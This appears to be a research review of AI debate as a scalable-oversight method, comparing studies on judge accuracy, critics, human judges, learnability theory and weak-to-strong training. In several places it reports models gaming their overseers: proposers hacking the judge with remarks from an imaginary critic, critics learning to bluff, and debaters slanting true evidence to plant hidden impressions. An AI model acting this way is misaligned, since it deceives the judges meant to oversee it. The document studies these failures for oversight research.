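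*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* found something similar with images. One or two players use search, without any training, to choose which four of an image's 36 cells a judge sees. The experimenters could set each player anywhere between choosing at random and choosing the best possible cells. With a fixed judge, accuracy with a lone player fell as the player's search improved, by between 3.1% and 22.8% depending on the images, while debate kept accuracy roughly level. But even at its best, debate was never more than 2.9% better than a lone player choosing cells at random, which amounts to averaging the judge's opinion over many random views. The post concludes that the adversary mostly protected the judge from exploitation and did little to uncover the truth.

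Averaging may matter less in training than in selection. A reward based on a single critique is noisy, and the noise can easily make best-of-10 selection pick the wrong solution. Over many small training updates, this noise tends to cancel out and mostly slows learning. Training therefore already gets some of the benefit of averaging, so the large advantage in the follow-up may overstate what extra critiques would add in training.

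### Whether the opponent must be trained

In their work on Gemini, Kenton and colleagues describe training the critic alongside the proposer as "essential", because their preliminary debates with frozen critics did no better than RLAIF and sometimes did worse. Gould and colleagues, by contrast, found a prompted critic sufficient on most questions. If Gould and colleagues are right, developers could avoid many of the difficulties of training two players, including critics that learn to overwhelm the judge.

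Neither side has strong evidence. Kenton and colleagues mention their frozen-critic runs in a single sentence, together with runs that allowed draws, and give no accuracies for them. The critics may have been poor, or the instructions unsuitable. Gould and colleagues give much more detail, but they did not train any models.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that training changes the proposer, while selection only picks from a fixed set of samples. All 50 solutions come from the same ordinary model, so the critic never has to judge solutions from a proposer that has learned to exploit its weaknesses. The Gemini baseline learned to fill its solutions with remarks from an imaginary critic, but selection could pick a solution with this trick only if Sonnet already used it in one of its 50 attempts. A static critic may work well at first and then fail as the proposer adapts. In *RLAC*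 (2025), where an external validator checked the critic's objections, a static critic's success rate at exposing faulty programs fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds of training.

Weak optimisation is a related explanation, which Gould and colleagues raise themselves. They argue that best-of-10 is strong enough to be informative because it raised proposers' win rates by more than 20 points and produced visible judge hacking. This is a good argument for the experiments without a critic, but the hacking largely disappeared once they added one, which left few errors for a stronger critic to correct. Some of the accuracy curves had begun to bend downwards under the strongest selection, and a trained critic might become useful beyond that point.

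The difference between the models may also matter. Sonnet 4.6 was a capable critic without further training, and programs and grids let a critic point to a specific input or cell that fails. The Gemini model still had to learn how to criticise contest mathematics. But Gould and colleagues could easily have missed a gain of a few points, because they used ten programming problems and 18 questions in the other two domains. Debate's advantage over RLAIF in the Gemini study was only about two points.

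Training the critic could also have helped in the Gemini runs for a reason unrelated to the quality of its critiques. In the main debates, the critic took up part of each batch, which slowed the proposer's learning and may have delayed judge hacking. With a frozen critic, the whole batch could go to the proposer. If Kenton and colleagues set up their preliminary runs that way, the proposer would have learned faster in them and may have started hacking the judge sooner.

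The results are compatible. A competent prompted critic probably accounts for most of the immediate improvement in how the judge ranks a model's current answers. Best-of-N selection can't be used to test whether the critic would keep providing that improvement through thousands of training updates.

### Selected answers are not a trained model's answers

Gould and colleagues did not tell their proposer about an opponent or a judge, whereas the proposers in the two reinforcement learning studies were told. For a programming problem, they asked it for a complete solution and nothing else. The 50 solutions are therefore ordinary standalone answers, and the share that are right estimates Sonnet's standalone accuracy with reasoning switched off.

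Selection doesn't change the accuracy of the model's own answers. If 15 of Sonnet's 50 solutions to a question are right and the nested selection returns a right one 80% of the time, a person who asks Sonnet that question directly will still get a right answer about 30% of the time. To reach 80%, a developer would have to generate the solutions and critiques and run the judge for every question a user asked, so that figure is the accuracy of the whole procedure.

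Training would have to improve answers to questions that no judge had scored, and it could do this much better or much worse than selection suggests. Gould and colleagues select separately for each question, so their method can't show whether a model would learn a general skill or what they call "universal judge-hacking" behaviours. In the Gemini runs, such tricks carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical ability did, so a reward that picks out good solutions one question at a time could still teach a model mostly tricks.

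Success under selection isn't sufficient for training to work, for the reasons above. Gould and colleagues agree, but they also call it necessary, which is too strong. Selection can only choose among answers and critiques that a model already produces, while training can make a rare success common. A protocol that fails with 50 samples from today's critic might work with a critic that has learned to find counterexamples reliably.

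They plan to compare their measure with full training runs. If those runs used the same plain instructions that produced the original 50 solutions, testing the trained model on new questions would directly measure its standalone accuracy.

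## How accurate the judge's verdicts are, and what theory says about learning from them

Gould and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a judge identify a model's correct answers. Many other experiments that train no debater measure only how often the judge's verdict is correct. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* uses this accuracy as a proxy for how useful the verdicts would be for training. It also notes that debate theory guarantees accurate supervision only once the debaters' training has converged. Two theoretical papers from late 2026 bear on how much a model could learn from such verdicts and which questions remain even when the verdicts are correct.

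### A critic that may agree

The most detailed measurements come from two works by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* covers programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. *When does debate help a weak judge?* added competition mathematics in June 2026.

A strong model proposes an answer. A second copy of the model reads it, reasons about it, and says whether it agrees. Both copies then make further speeches at the same time, and a weaker model from the same family decides whether the answer is right. In open consultancy, the baseline, the proposer defends the same answer with no critic. Because every format uses the same answers, any difference between formats comes from the judge. The table shows how much better the judge did under debate than under consultancy, in percentage points with 95% intervals. Balanced accuracy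 is the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones.

| Task | Debater / judge | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 (5.0 to 17.5) | +14.0 (6.3 to 22.1) |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +10.9 (4.2 to 17.6) | +13.1 (4.8 to 21.2) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +7.6 (5.2 to 9.7) | +14.3 (10.8 to 17.5) |
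| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.3 (−0.4 to 3.1) | +1.1 (−1.1 to 3.1) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +0.6 (−2.2 to 3.4) | −0.7 (−3.9 to 2.4) |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +2.5 (1.0 to 4.1) | +6.3 (3.2 to 9.5) |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +5.0 (1.8 to 8.1) | +5.8 (2.6 to 9.2) |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +1.5 (−0.5 to 3.4) | +2.3 (−0.8 to 5.2) |

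Compared with consultancy, debate clearly helped in five of the eight cases, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. But consultancy isn't always the right comparison for training. In the Gemini study, the baseline judge saw only the proposed solution, with no later speech in its defence. Elasky and colleagues also tested this format, and on mathematics the judge did better with it than with full consultancy, where the extra speeches led it to accept more wrong answers. With the gpt-oss models, the judge did about as well from the answer alone as after a debate (0.750 against 0.746 on the paper's main measure, macro-F1). With the weaker Qwen pair, it did better from the answer alone (0.625 against 0.575). On code, however, debate raised the judge's score with the stronger Qwen pair from 0.661 to 0.833.

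A commenter on the post objected that a critic free to agree sounds more like a "scaffolded grader" than an adversary. Elasky and colleagues accept that their game isn't adversarial and plan to train models on both adversarial and non-adversarial games. Their results show how much an untrained, mostly honest critic helps a judge. A critic trained to win may help less, because the critics in both reinforcement learning studies learned to attack nearly everything.

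### When the critic knows more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes that debate succeeds only when the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. In the two code pairings where debate failed, the critic had almost no such advantage. Models were better at checking answers than at producing them in every pairing, including the two that failed, so that ability alone isn't enough.

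The judge must also check what the critic says. In a review of transcripts that ended in correct verdicts, the judges that benefited from debate had worked through the problem themselves at least 91% of the time when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one, because it tended to summarise the critic's view instead.

In the later post, Elasky and colleagues are less confident that the successful judges were really checking. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is because questions that fool a strong critic are probably harder, but they now think much of the benefit comes from the judge simply agreeing with the critic, which is a better classifier. If so, training against these verdicts would be close to training against the critic's own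 opinion. That could work well while the critic is honest, but the judge would also tend to believe a critic that was rewarded for persuasion.

The evidence for this condition comes from only five pairings, but a further test supports it. When the stronger Qwen debaters had a judge as large as they were, debate's advantage over consultancy on code shrank from 14.0 points of macro-F1 to 3.3, because the verdicts after consultancy became much better while those after debate hardly changed. Simplifying the smaller judge's instructions reduced the advantage to 7.3 points for the same reason. So a developer with access to a better judge may gain as much by using it as by adding a critic.

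Rebuttals rarely changed the judge's verdict, which was the same with and without them in 94–99% of cases across the paper's three successful pairings. This agrees with Arnesen and colleagues' result on reading comprehension, but Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge did benefit from a rebuttal during training, possibly because their critic had learned to bluff and the proposer had false accusations to answer. The 2026 paper explicitly leaves open whether rebuttals are useful in training.

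The choice of tasks also calls for some caution. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, the judge accepted 90% of wrong answers under debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the answer. They traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous specifications, flagged problems in 646 of the tasks, and dropped the dataset from their main comparison. The faults were real, since their review independently found nine of ten bugs that users had already reported. But tasks that nobody can check automatically are likely to be at least as ambiguous.

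### The dispute over macro-F1

The paper's main measure, macro-F1, averages two scores, one for recognising right answers and one for recognising wrong ones. With the four counts from the MCC formula (TP for right answers accepted, TN for wrong ones rejected, and FP and FN for the two kinds of error),

macro-F1 = ½ × [2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)]

The researchers chose macro-F1 because a judge that accepts every answer can still score well on plain accuracy. Accepting every answer from Opus 4.6 would give a judge 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

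The same commenter pointed out that macro-F1 is also biased, because it favours judges that split their verdicts more evenly between accepting and rejecting. Suppose half of the answers are right and two judges guess at random. The judge that accepts half of the answers scores 0.50, while the one that accepts 90% scores about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges accept answers more often, so it could score lower than debate on macro-F1 even if it is just as informative.

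Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating what random judges would score if they accepted answers as often as the real judges did. For the stronger Qwen pair on code, the random judges scored 0.498 under debate and 0.487 under consultancy, so the bias explains about one point of the 14-point gap. They also recalculated the results with Youden's index J, which is zero for a judge that guesses at random. Debate's advantage remained significant in all five successful cases.

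This reply settles the objection, and J is also the more useful statistic for training because of its role in Rad and colleagues' theory. The published figures for the stronger Qwen pair on code imply that the judge accepted about 95% of right answers in both formats. It accepted about 62% of wrong answers under consultancy and 33% under debate, so J rose from about 0.34 to 0.62. Both values are positive, so in the theory, training on either set of verdicts would eventually teach the model to answer correctly, and training on the debate verdicts would be faster.

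### Human judges and weaker models

Carro and colleagues compared human judges with model judges on factual claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. For each of 100 subtopics, they wrote one true and one false statement and assigned one to each of two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Each of the 507 human participants took part in only one condition (a debate, a consultancy or a form of group judgement). The researchers added no beliefs to the model judges in the table.

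| Judge and format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People became significantly more accurate after reading a debate (p = 0.028). GPT-5.2 judges also improved significantly and Gemma judges became significantly less accurate, but the changes for the other three models in the table were not significant. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for human oversight but doubtful for training pipelines that rely on weaker models as judges.

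The human result is weaker than this suggests. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. In groups of that size, a final accuracy of 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing, and the nine-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy has a margin of error of about 15 points. The debate group also started well below 50%, so it had more room to improve. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised final accuracy to 65.3%.

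The model judges also had little to gain from debate, because most of the facts were probably in their training data. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, which fits the reading-comprehension results.

In a further experiment, more relevant to training, the researchers instructed the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to hold either a correct or a false general belief. After debate, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was correct and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Average accuracy across the two conditions stayed close to 50%, but a debater defending the false statement would have won about 92% of the time before the misinformed judges. Training on those verdicts would teach a model the judges' mistake. The judges may partly have been following their instructions, which told them to answer from the given perspective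 but also to change their minds for good reasons. Still, a judge in real training could hold a false belief just as firmly, and accuracy averaged over all topics wouldn't reveal it.

### Whether telling the truth pays

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong way to evaluate an oversight protocol. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses its answer freely and the judge always believes it. This judge would be very accurate, because current models usually tell the truth. But it would reward a lie as much as the truth, so the protocol would give the model no incentive to stay honest.

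Their alternative, the agent score difference, compares what a model earns in two separate debates about the same question:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer when the model argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer when the model argues for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. A positive difference means that the model does better by telling the truth, but for OpenTrust the difference is zero.

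For their experiment, they replaced the logarithms with a squared-error score to avoid infinite values. As printed, their formula simplifies to 2 × [p(true) − p(false)], which is twice Youden's index if we read the two probabilities as acceptance rates. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on its length and speaking order. A judge that heard a single argument scored 1.23, about the same as a judge that heard nothing, and consultancy with questions from the judge scored only 0.28 to 0.37. The experiment used only 100 grade-school mathematics problems and one judge, GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also had to tell the models which answer to defend, so the models' lies may not resemble those of a model that had learned to deceive.

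The measure has the advantage, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues don't emphasise, of comparing a true and a false answer to the same question, as many training algorithms do when they subtract a question's average reward. J calculated across a mixed pool of questions can be misleading. Suppose the pool has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and a model answers 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones correctly. A judge that accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one accepts 75% of right answers and 12.5% of wrong ones, so its J is 0.625. But it gives the same reward to every answer to any one question, so a model trained with one of these algorithms learns nothing from it. Some of the debate advantage that Elasky and colleagues found could come from judges getting better at recognising hard questions. They would need several answers to each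 question to find out.

### Learning from an unknown judge

Most theory about debate asks which strategy would win before a known judge. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, instead study debaters that must discover how the judge decides. In their model, debate is a sequence of rounds:

1. The environment poses a question with two possible answers.
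2. The proposer states an answer.
3. The proposer and a responder take turns giving arguments from a finite list.
4. A verifier, which plays the role of the judge, returns a verdict.

The debaters never see the true answer. They know only a set of verifiers that contains the real one. For every question, the proposer can find arguments that win against any response if and only if the proposer's answer is true. The paper counts how often the proposer's own answer is wrong, so its results are more relevant to the accuracy of a model's answers than results about verdicts are.

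The first problem is that a proposer can win without being right. One example has a single question and two possible arguments, one sound and one unsound. The verdict is always the true answer if the proposer uses the sound argument, and whatever the responder says if it uses the unsound one. A sensible proposer keeps any combination of answer and argument that has not yet lost. Against a responder that always disagrees, it settles on the true answer after at most 1.5 losses on average. But if the responder always agrees, the proposer has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the unsound argument, and it then wins every round with that wrong answer.

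A responder that cares only about its worst-case number of losses has no reason to avoid this, because an unbeatable argument would make it lose every round whatever it did. Lechner and colleagues recommend judging debaters by regret, which leaves out losses that no responder could have avoided. They prove that the proposer's mistakes never exceed the two debaters' combined regret. In practice, reinforcement learning rewards a critic for its average success, so the critic would normally learn to disagree in this example. But the example shows why a critic that fails to challenge wrong answers can let training settle on them.

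### Competing and cooperating debaters

Even minimising worst-case regret doesn't guarantee that debaters learn. In another example, competing debaters that do this can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters that cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake. On most questions in this example, the proposer knows the answer but has to guess which argument will work, so it can't avoid losing half of those debates. A proposer that guesses forever on the one question whose answer it doesn't know loses no more often than that, so its strategy still counts as optimal. A competing proposer that remembered the verdict on that question would also be optimal, and would make at most one mistake. The theorem therefore shows that competing debaters can minimise worst-case regret without learning, but not that competition prevents them from learning.

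Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating debaters. They define a quantity for such debaters, the debate learning dimension, which equals the smallest number of mistakes a deterministic pair can guarantee. But their cooperating debaters already have the goal of answering correctly. A developer would have to create that goal with rewards, and without known answers the only available reward is the judge's verdict. Debate also has an opponent because the proposer may not be trying to tell the truth.

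### What wrong verdicts cost

The paper's results on noisy verifiers are more worrying. Suppose the verdict is wrong in at most k rounds and the debate learning dimension is d. For some sets of verifiers, every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to kd. One method for cooperating debaters makes at most 16kd mistakes on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees labels and k of them are wrong, the best methods make about k mistakes plus an amount that grows more slowly. Debaters do worse because they see only verdicts and can't tell which of their past answers were wrong.

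Rad and colleagues find that training can tolerate many errors as long as J stays positive, but they assume that errors occur at fixed rates. The debate bound is stricter because it covers the worst possible pattern of errors. In the Qwen code experiment, about 12% of the verdicts after debate were wrong. At that rate, 16kd is larger than the total number of rounds even when d is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Real judges probably fall between the two assumptions, because a model in training can learn to find their errors, but those errors aren't arranged to do the most damage.

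### Right verdicts and slanted arguments

Even if every verdict is correct, a model may still be able to mislead in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could correctly argue that it is unsafe and win with true evidence, but choose evidence that suggests neglected maintenance was to blame. The judge would then reach the correct verdict but also form an impression about the cause that nobody had asked for or checked.

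To analyse this mathematically, they use a protocol in which a debater defends a long random computation by reporting the probability of each step's outcome. A cross-examiner can challenge any report, and the verifier then checks that step by sampling. The debater also wants to communicate a hidden fact, which has two possible values, so it shifts every report slightly upwards or downwards according to that value. Let Δ be the size of the shift, T the number of steps, and d a number that grows with how sensitive the final result is to small errors. The main results are:

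- If Δ is below 1/(16d), the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the original computation accepts the claim.
- The information revealed about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the verifier could know the fact completely.

These results assume that the cross-examiner is honest, and the second also assumes that no step is nearly certain and that the hidden fact starts out uncertain. The leak can be very slow. At the lowest sensitivity the theorems allow, d is 150, so Δ must be below 1/2,400 and Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. A real debater choosing among true pieces of evidence has far more freedom than this, so the bridge example is a more serious concern than one would judge from these numbers. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the cross-examiner challenge a consistent bias over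 many recent steps, which catches smaller shifts but gives the verifier more work.

This paper includes no training experiments. It implies that a reward based only on the verdict wouldn't remove a hidden aim that a model already had, though not that debate training would create one. A model could therefore become more accurate under such a reward while its answers remained slanted, which matters if the goal is honesty.

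### Why better verdicts don't settle the question

A model's answers can improve without better verdicts, because a flawed judge can still reward right answers more than wrong ones. This is probably why Wells and colleagues' proposer improved while its judge got worse. In another test of random reward errors, Plesner and colleagues varied the rates of wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted programs separately. When the checker rejected 5% of correct programs and accepted 30% of wrong ones, the model's best average score was 0.905. With the same rejection rate but 50% of wrong programs accepted, it was 0.878. The Qwen judge accepted 33% of wrong programs after debate and 62% after consultancy, so a large improvement in verdicts might raise a trained model's score by only a few points. However, each of Plesner and colleagues' scores comes from a single run, and the model couldn't learn to exploit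 the checker's errors because they were random.

More accurate verdicts also don't guarantee faster learning. Razin and colleagues prove that a language model can learn more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from a much less accurate one if the accurate model's rewards barely vary. A positive J doesn't guarantee visible progress either. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the share of wrong programs that passed the tests stayed flat in two of three model families, although the theory predicts it will eventually shrink. In one follow-up, it was still flat after twice as much training.

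The judges in these experiments also evaluated answers and arguments from models that had not yet trained against them. As the Gemini baseline showed, a judge can become much less reliable once that training begins. Measuring a judge's accuracy beforehand can rule out a hopeless judge, but it can't show how accurate the judge will be during training. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the debaters gave identical answers with and without a critic, so the judge's large gains did not change what a user would have received from the model.

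## Models trained on labels, votes or transcripts that debates produced

Better verdicts change the answers users receive only if someone trains a model on those verdicts. Several groups have trained models on labels, votes or transcripts from debates, then tested each model on its own. They therefore reported standalone accuracy, which the Gemini and Qwen studies did not. But none of these groups trained a model to win arguments before a judge, so their results are only indirect evidence about debate training.

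### Strong students of weaker teachers

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model trains on a weaker model's labels and becomes more accurate than its teacher. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI began this line of research in 2023 with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using the setup as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The student could learn to copy its teacher's mistakes, but Burns and colleagues hoped it would outperform the teacher because a strong model has usually learned a lot about a task before fine-tuning, so the labels only have to bring that knowledge out.

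When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap on language tasks. Adding a training term that reinforced GPT-4's own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Burns and colleagues warn that today's models have been trained on a great deal of human-level writing, which may make human-level ability easier to bring out than superhuman ability.

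### Debates that inform the teacher

A more accurate teacher should produce a more accurate student, and debate is one way to improve the teacher. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes an early version, in which a weak model labelled science questions after reading arguments from two opposed models. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also trained the weak model to make use of the arguments. Their method has four steps:

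1. Two copies of the strong model, Qwen-14B, debate whether a proposed answer is correct. One defends the answer, the other lists flaws, and the first replies.
2. Weak models, copies of Qwen-7B, train on half of the questions. They see the debate transcripts and the correct labels.
3. Four weak models, each trained on different debates about the same questions, label the other half. The average of their predictions becomes the label.
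4. Another copy of Qwen-14B trains on these labels and learns to predict whether a proposed answer is correct.

The student does not debate and is not rewarded for persuading anyone. The debaters' weights never change. Producing the student's training labels requires no answer key, although its teachers were trained with one.

The arguments could be crude. In the paper's example, the question is what lifts scrap iron, and the proposed answer is electromagnets. The second debater claims that their magnetic fields are too weak to lift heavy objects, and the first replies only that electromagnets do lift magnetic materials. This reply merely contradicts the claim, though Lang and colleagues regard this kind of reply as exposing a false claim.

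The experiments tested the method on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA) and human preferences between chatbot replies (AnthropicHH), with each task converted into a choice between two labels.

| Task | Weak model | Student, ordinary weak labels | Student, debate-informed labels | Student, correct labels | Gap recovered without debate | Gap recovered with debate |
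|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44% | 76% |
| BoolQ | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51% | 69% |
| CosmosQA | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30% | 57% |
| AnthropicHH | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35% | 70% |

The student improved on all four tasks, but only by 0.6 to 1.1 points. These gains look large as percentages of the gap because the gaps are small, between 2.0 and 3.9 points. The paper's table has no error bars. On a test of 2,000 items, an accuracy of 92% would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the gain on any one task could easily be due to chance. The preference task adds almost no evidence, because even the student trained on correct labels did about as well as guessing.

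Debate recovered between 37% and 58% of the gap when the gap is measured from the student trained on ordinary weak labels instead of from the weak model. This is closer to how Kenton and colleagues arrived at 45% in mathematics.

### One debate or several

Most of the improvement came from combining weak teacher models that had read different debates. With one teacher and one debate per question, the student gained 0.2 points on three tasks and nothing on the fourth, so its average gain was about a fifth of the full method's. Four teachers that read the same debates and differed only in their fine-tuning seed added at most another 0.2 points. Giving each teacher its own debates produced the rest of the gain. In Gould and colleagues' follow-up, averaging over many critiques similarly helped more than picking the strongest one.

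Lang and colleagues also replaced the debates with consultancy on randomly assigned answers. The student did no better than with ordinary weak labels. It did about as badly with market-making, in which a single debater argues against whatever the weak model currently believes. These results suggest that text from the strong model isn't enough by itself. But both alternatives had only one turn, compared with three in debate, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that this form of consultancy is a weak baseline. The paper is also unclear about whether these alternatives used four weak models. A better control would give four weak models separate explanations from a strong model that chose its own answer.

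Longer debates made the student less accurate, apparently because the debaters struggled with long transcripts. Accuracy jumped when Lang and colleagues used four weak models instead of three, then stayed about level with five and six. Averaging over more models normally helps a little less with each one added, so the sudden jump may be another sign of noise.

Researchers have also improved weak teachers without debate. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combines several weak models' predictions token by token. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes a method that improves both the labels and the questions, and that recovered up to 100% of the gap in mathematics for some models. An improvement in a student trained with debate is therefore only weak evidence that the opposing arguments caused it.

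### Rewarding agreement with the group

The other two studies use a cooperative procedure that researchers also call multi-agent debate. Several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. The copies have no assigned sides, there is no judge, and there is no penalty for changing an answer.

In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate for two rounds and treated the majority answer after the second round as the target. The version that worked best overall then used DPO to train the model to prefer solutions that reached this answer over solutions that did not. This needs no answer key. The majority can be wrong, but across 742 problems, 68% of majority solutions were correct, compared with 28% of minority solutions.

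They trained four small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and then had each one answer new questions alone. The table shows results on competition problems (MATH) and grade-school problems (GSM8K). "Plain votes" means that DPO used the majority answer from the first round, before the copies had read each other's work.

| Model | MATH, before | MATH, plain votes | MATH, debate votes | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, plain votes | GSM8K, debate votes |
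|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | 9.4% | 11.7% | 26.1% | 26.4% | 42.3% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3B | 40.2% | 43.6% | 52.7% | 72.8% | 74.4% | 76.5% |
| Phi 4B | 39.8% | 39.9% | 46.7% | 76.4% | 82.3% | 83.7% |
| Llama 8B | 36.0% | 39.7% | 53.1% | 67.8% | 80.7% | 86.0% |

Models trained on debate votes did better than models trained on plain votes in all eight comparisons, by an average of 7.6 points. This is the best evidence from these studies that an exchange of arguments can improve training data. The training algorithm also mattered a lot. When plain votes supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, Qwen did slightly better than it had with debate votes and DPO, but both Llama models became much worse at GSM8K.

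### Learning to finish an answer

Part of the improvement came from the models learning to finish their solutions within the length limit. Samanta and colleagues limited each solution to 256 tokens, somewhat under 200 words, and before training Qwen reached that limit without finishing on 82.8% of MATH problems. Doubling the limit raised the untrained model's accuracy from 10.4% to 32.8%, a larger gain than training produced under the original limit. The same change raised the untrained 3-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy from 32.0% to 60.8%. With the longer limit, a Llama trained on three sets of mathematics problems was only 6.4 points better than the untrained one on MATH, and no better on GSM8K.

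Samanta and colleagues attribute 69% to 100% of their gains to better reasoning. They calculate that letting Qwen finish its solutions would have added nothing on MATH, which is hard to reconcile with the 22-point rise from a longer limit on response length. Some of the improvement was real, however, since Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K still rose from 50.8% to 75.5% under a limit that no response reached. Its gain on MATH shrank from 15 points to 6 under that limit.

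The same problem affects the tests on subjects outside the training data. After training on mathematics, Qwen's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, rose from 3.8% to 63.4%. Guessing would score 20%, so the untrained model was clearly failing to give answers the scoring program could read. If we also count correct answers in the wrong format, the gain falls from 60 points to 21. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, Qwen rose from under 1% to about 17% and Llama to about 11%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, and even with the longer limit both models reached only about 24%, so these results are not evidence of better scientific reasoning.

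The gain on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, is more convincing. Qwen improved from 48.3% to 76.0%, and by 20 points with the longer limit. But models trained on correct answers improved about as much on all three unfamiliar tests, so the transfer doesn't seem to depend on debate.

### Debate, Train, Evolve

Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, also trained a single model on the outcome of cooperative debates. They instructed each copy of the model to look for errors in its own answer, criticise two other solutions, and give a new reasoning step if it changed its answer. The debate ended when all copies agreed. If they still disagreed after a fixed number of rounds, a majority vote decided the answer. On GSM-Plus, a set of harder variations on GSM8K problems, the instructions cut the rate at which copies switched to another copy's wrong answer without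 new reasoning from 28% to 13%.

The paper presents this as training on debate traces, meaning the recorded arguments. But the published reward depends only on the final answer, the format and the length:

reward = 2 × (1 if the answer matches the group's, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × (format score) + 0.5 × exp(−length/120)

The length is measured in tokens. The model writes its own solutions during training and gets most of its reward for reaching the answer the group settled on.

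| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | GSM-Plus, before | GSM-Plus, three-copy debate | GSM-Plus, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 62.8% | 73.1% | 42.0% | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| Qwen 3B | 84.1% | 86.1% | 61.8% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 90.7% | 88.3% | 68.6% | 74.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 92.8% | 93.7% | 71.8% | 77.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3B | 72.6% | 75.1% | 45.7% | 51.1% | 53.8% |
| Llama 8B | 81.7% | 86.8% | 55.6% | 60.8% | 66.2% |

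On GSM-Plus, every trained model did better alone than three untrained copies in a debate. The average gain over the original models was 8.9 points. But the appendix lists six training configurations for each model, and most figures in the main table come from whichever configuration scored highest on the test questions. The average gain on GSM-Plus across all six is 4.9 points. The appendix also gives the largest Qwen model's best result as 75.9%, three points lower than in the main table.

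Some configurations failed completely. In one, the larger Llama scored 84.9% on GSM8K after 5,000 training steps and 0.15% after 10,000. This makes reporting the best configuration particularly misleading for a method meant to work without correct answers, because a developer without those answers couldn't choose it the same way.

The abstract reports an average gain of 5.8% on benchmarks outside the training data, more than the detailed results support. Models trained on GSM8K gained 5.1 points on GSM-Plus, but GSM-Plus isn't really a new domain. On CommonsenseQA and two sets of school science questions, the average gains ranged from 1.7 to 2.5 points, and the smallest model lost accuracy on two of the three.

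### Votes, samples and distillation

As with the Gemini model, some of these gains may come from more consistent answers rather than new ability. Suppose a model answers seven questions correctly 60% of the time and three others 40% of the time, and its wrong answers to any one question are always the same. Its average accuracy is 54%. If training makes it always give its more common answer to each question, it will get the first seven right and the other three wrong every time, so its accuracy will rise to 70%.

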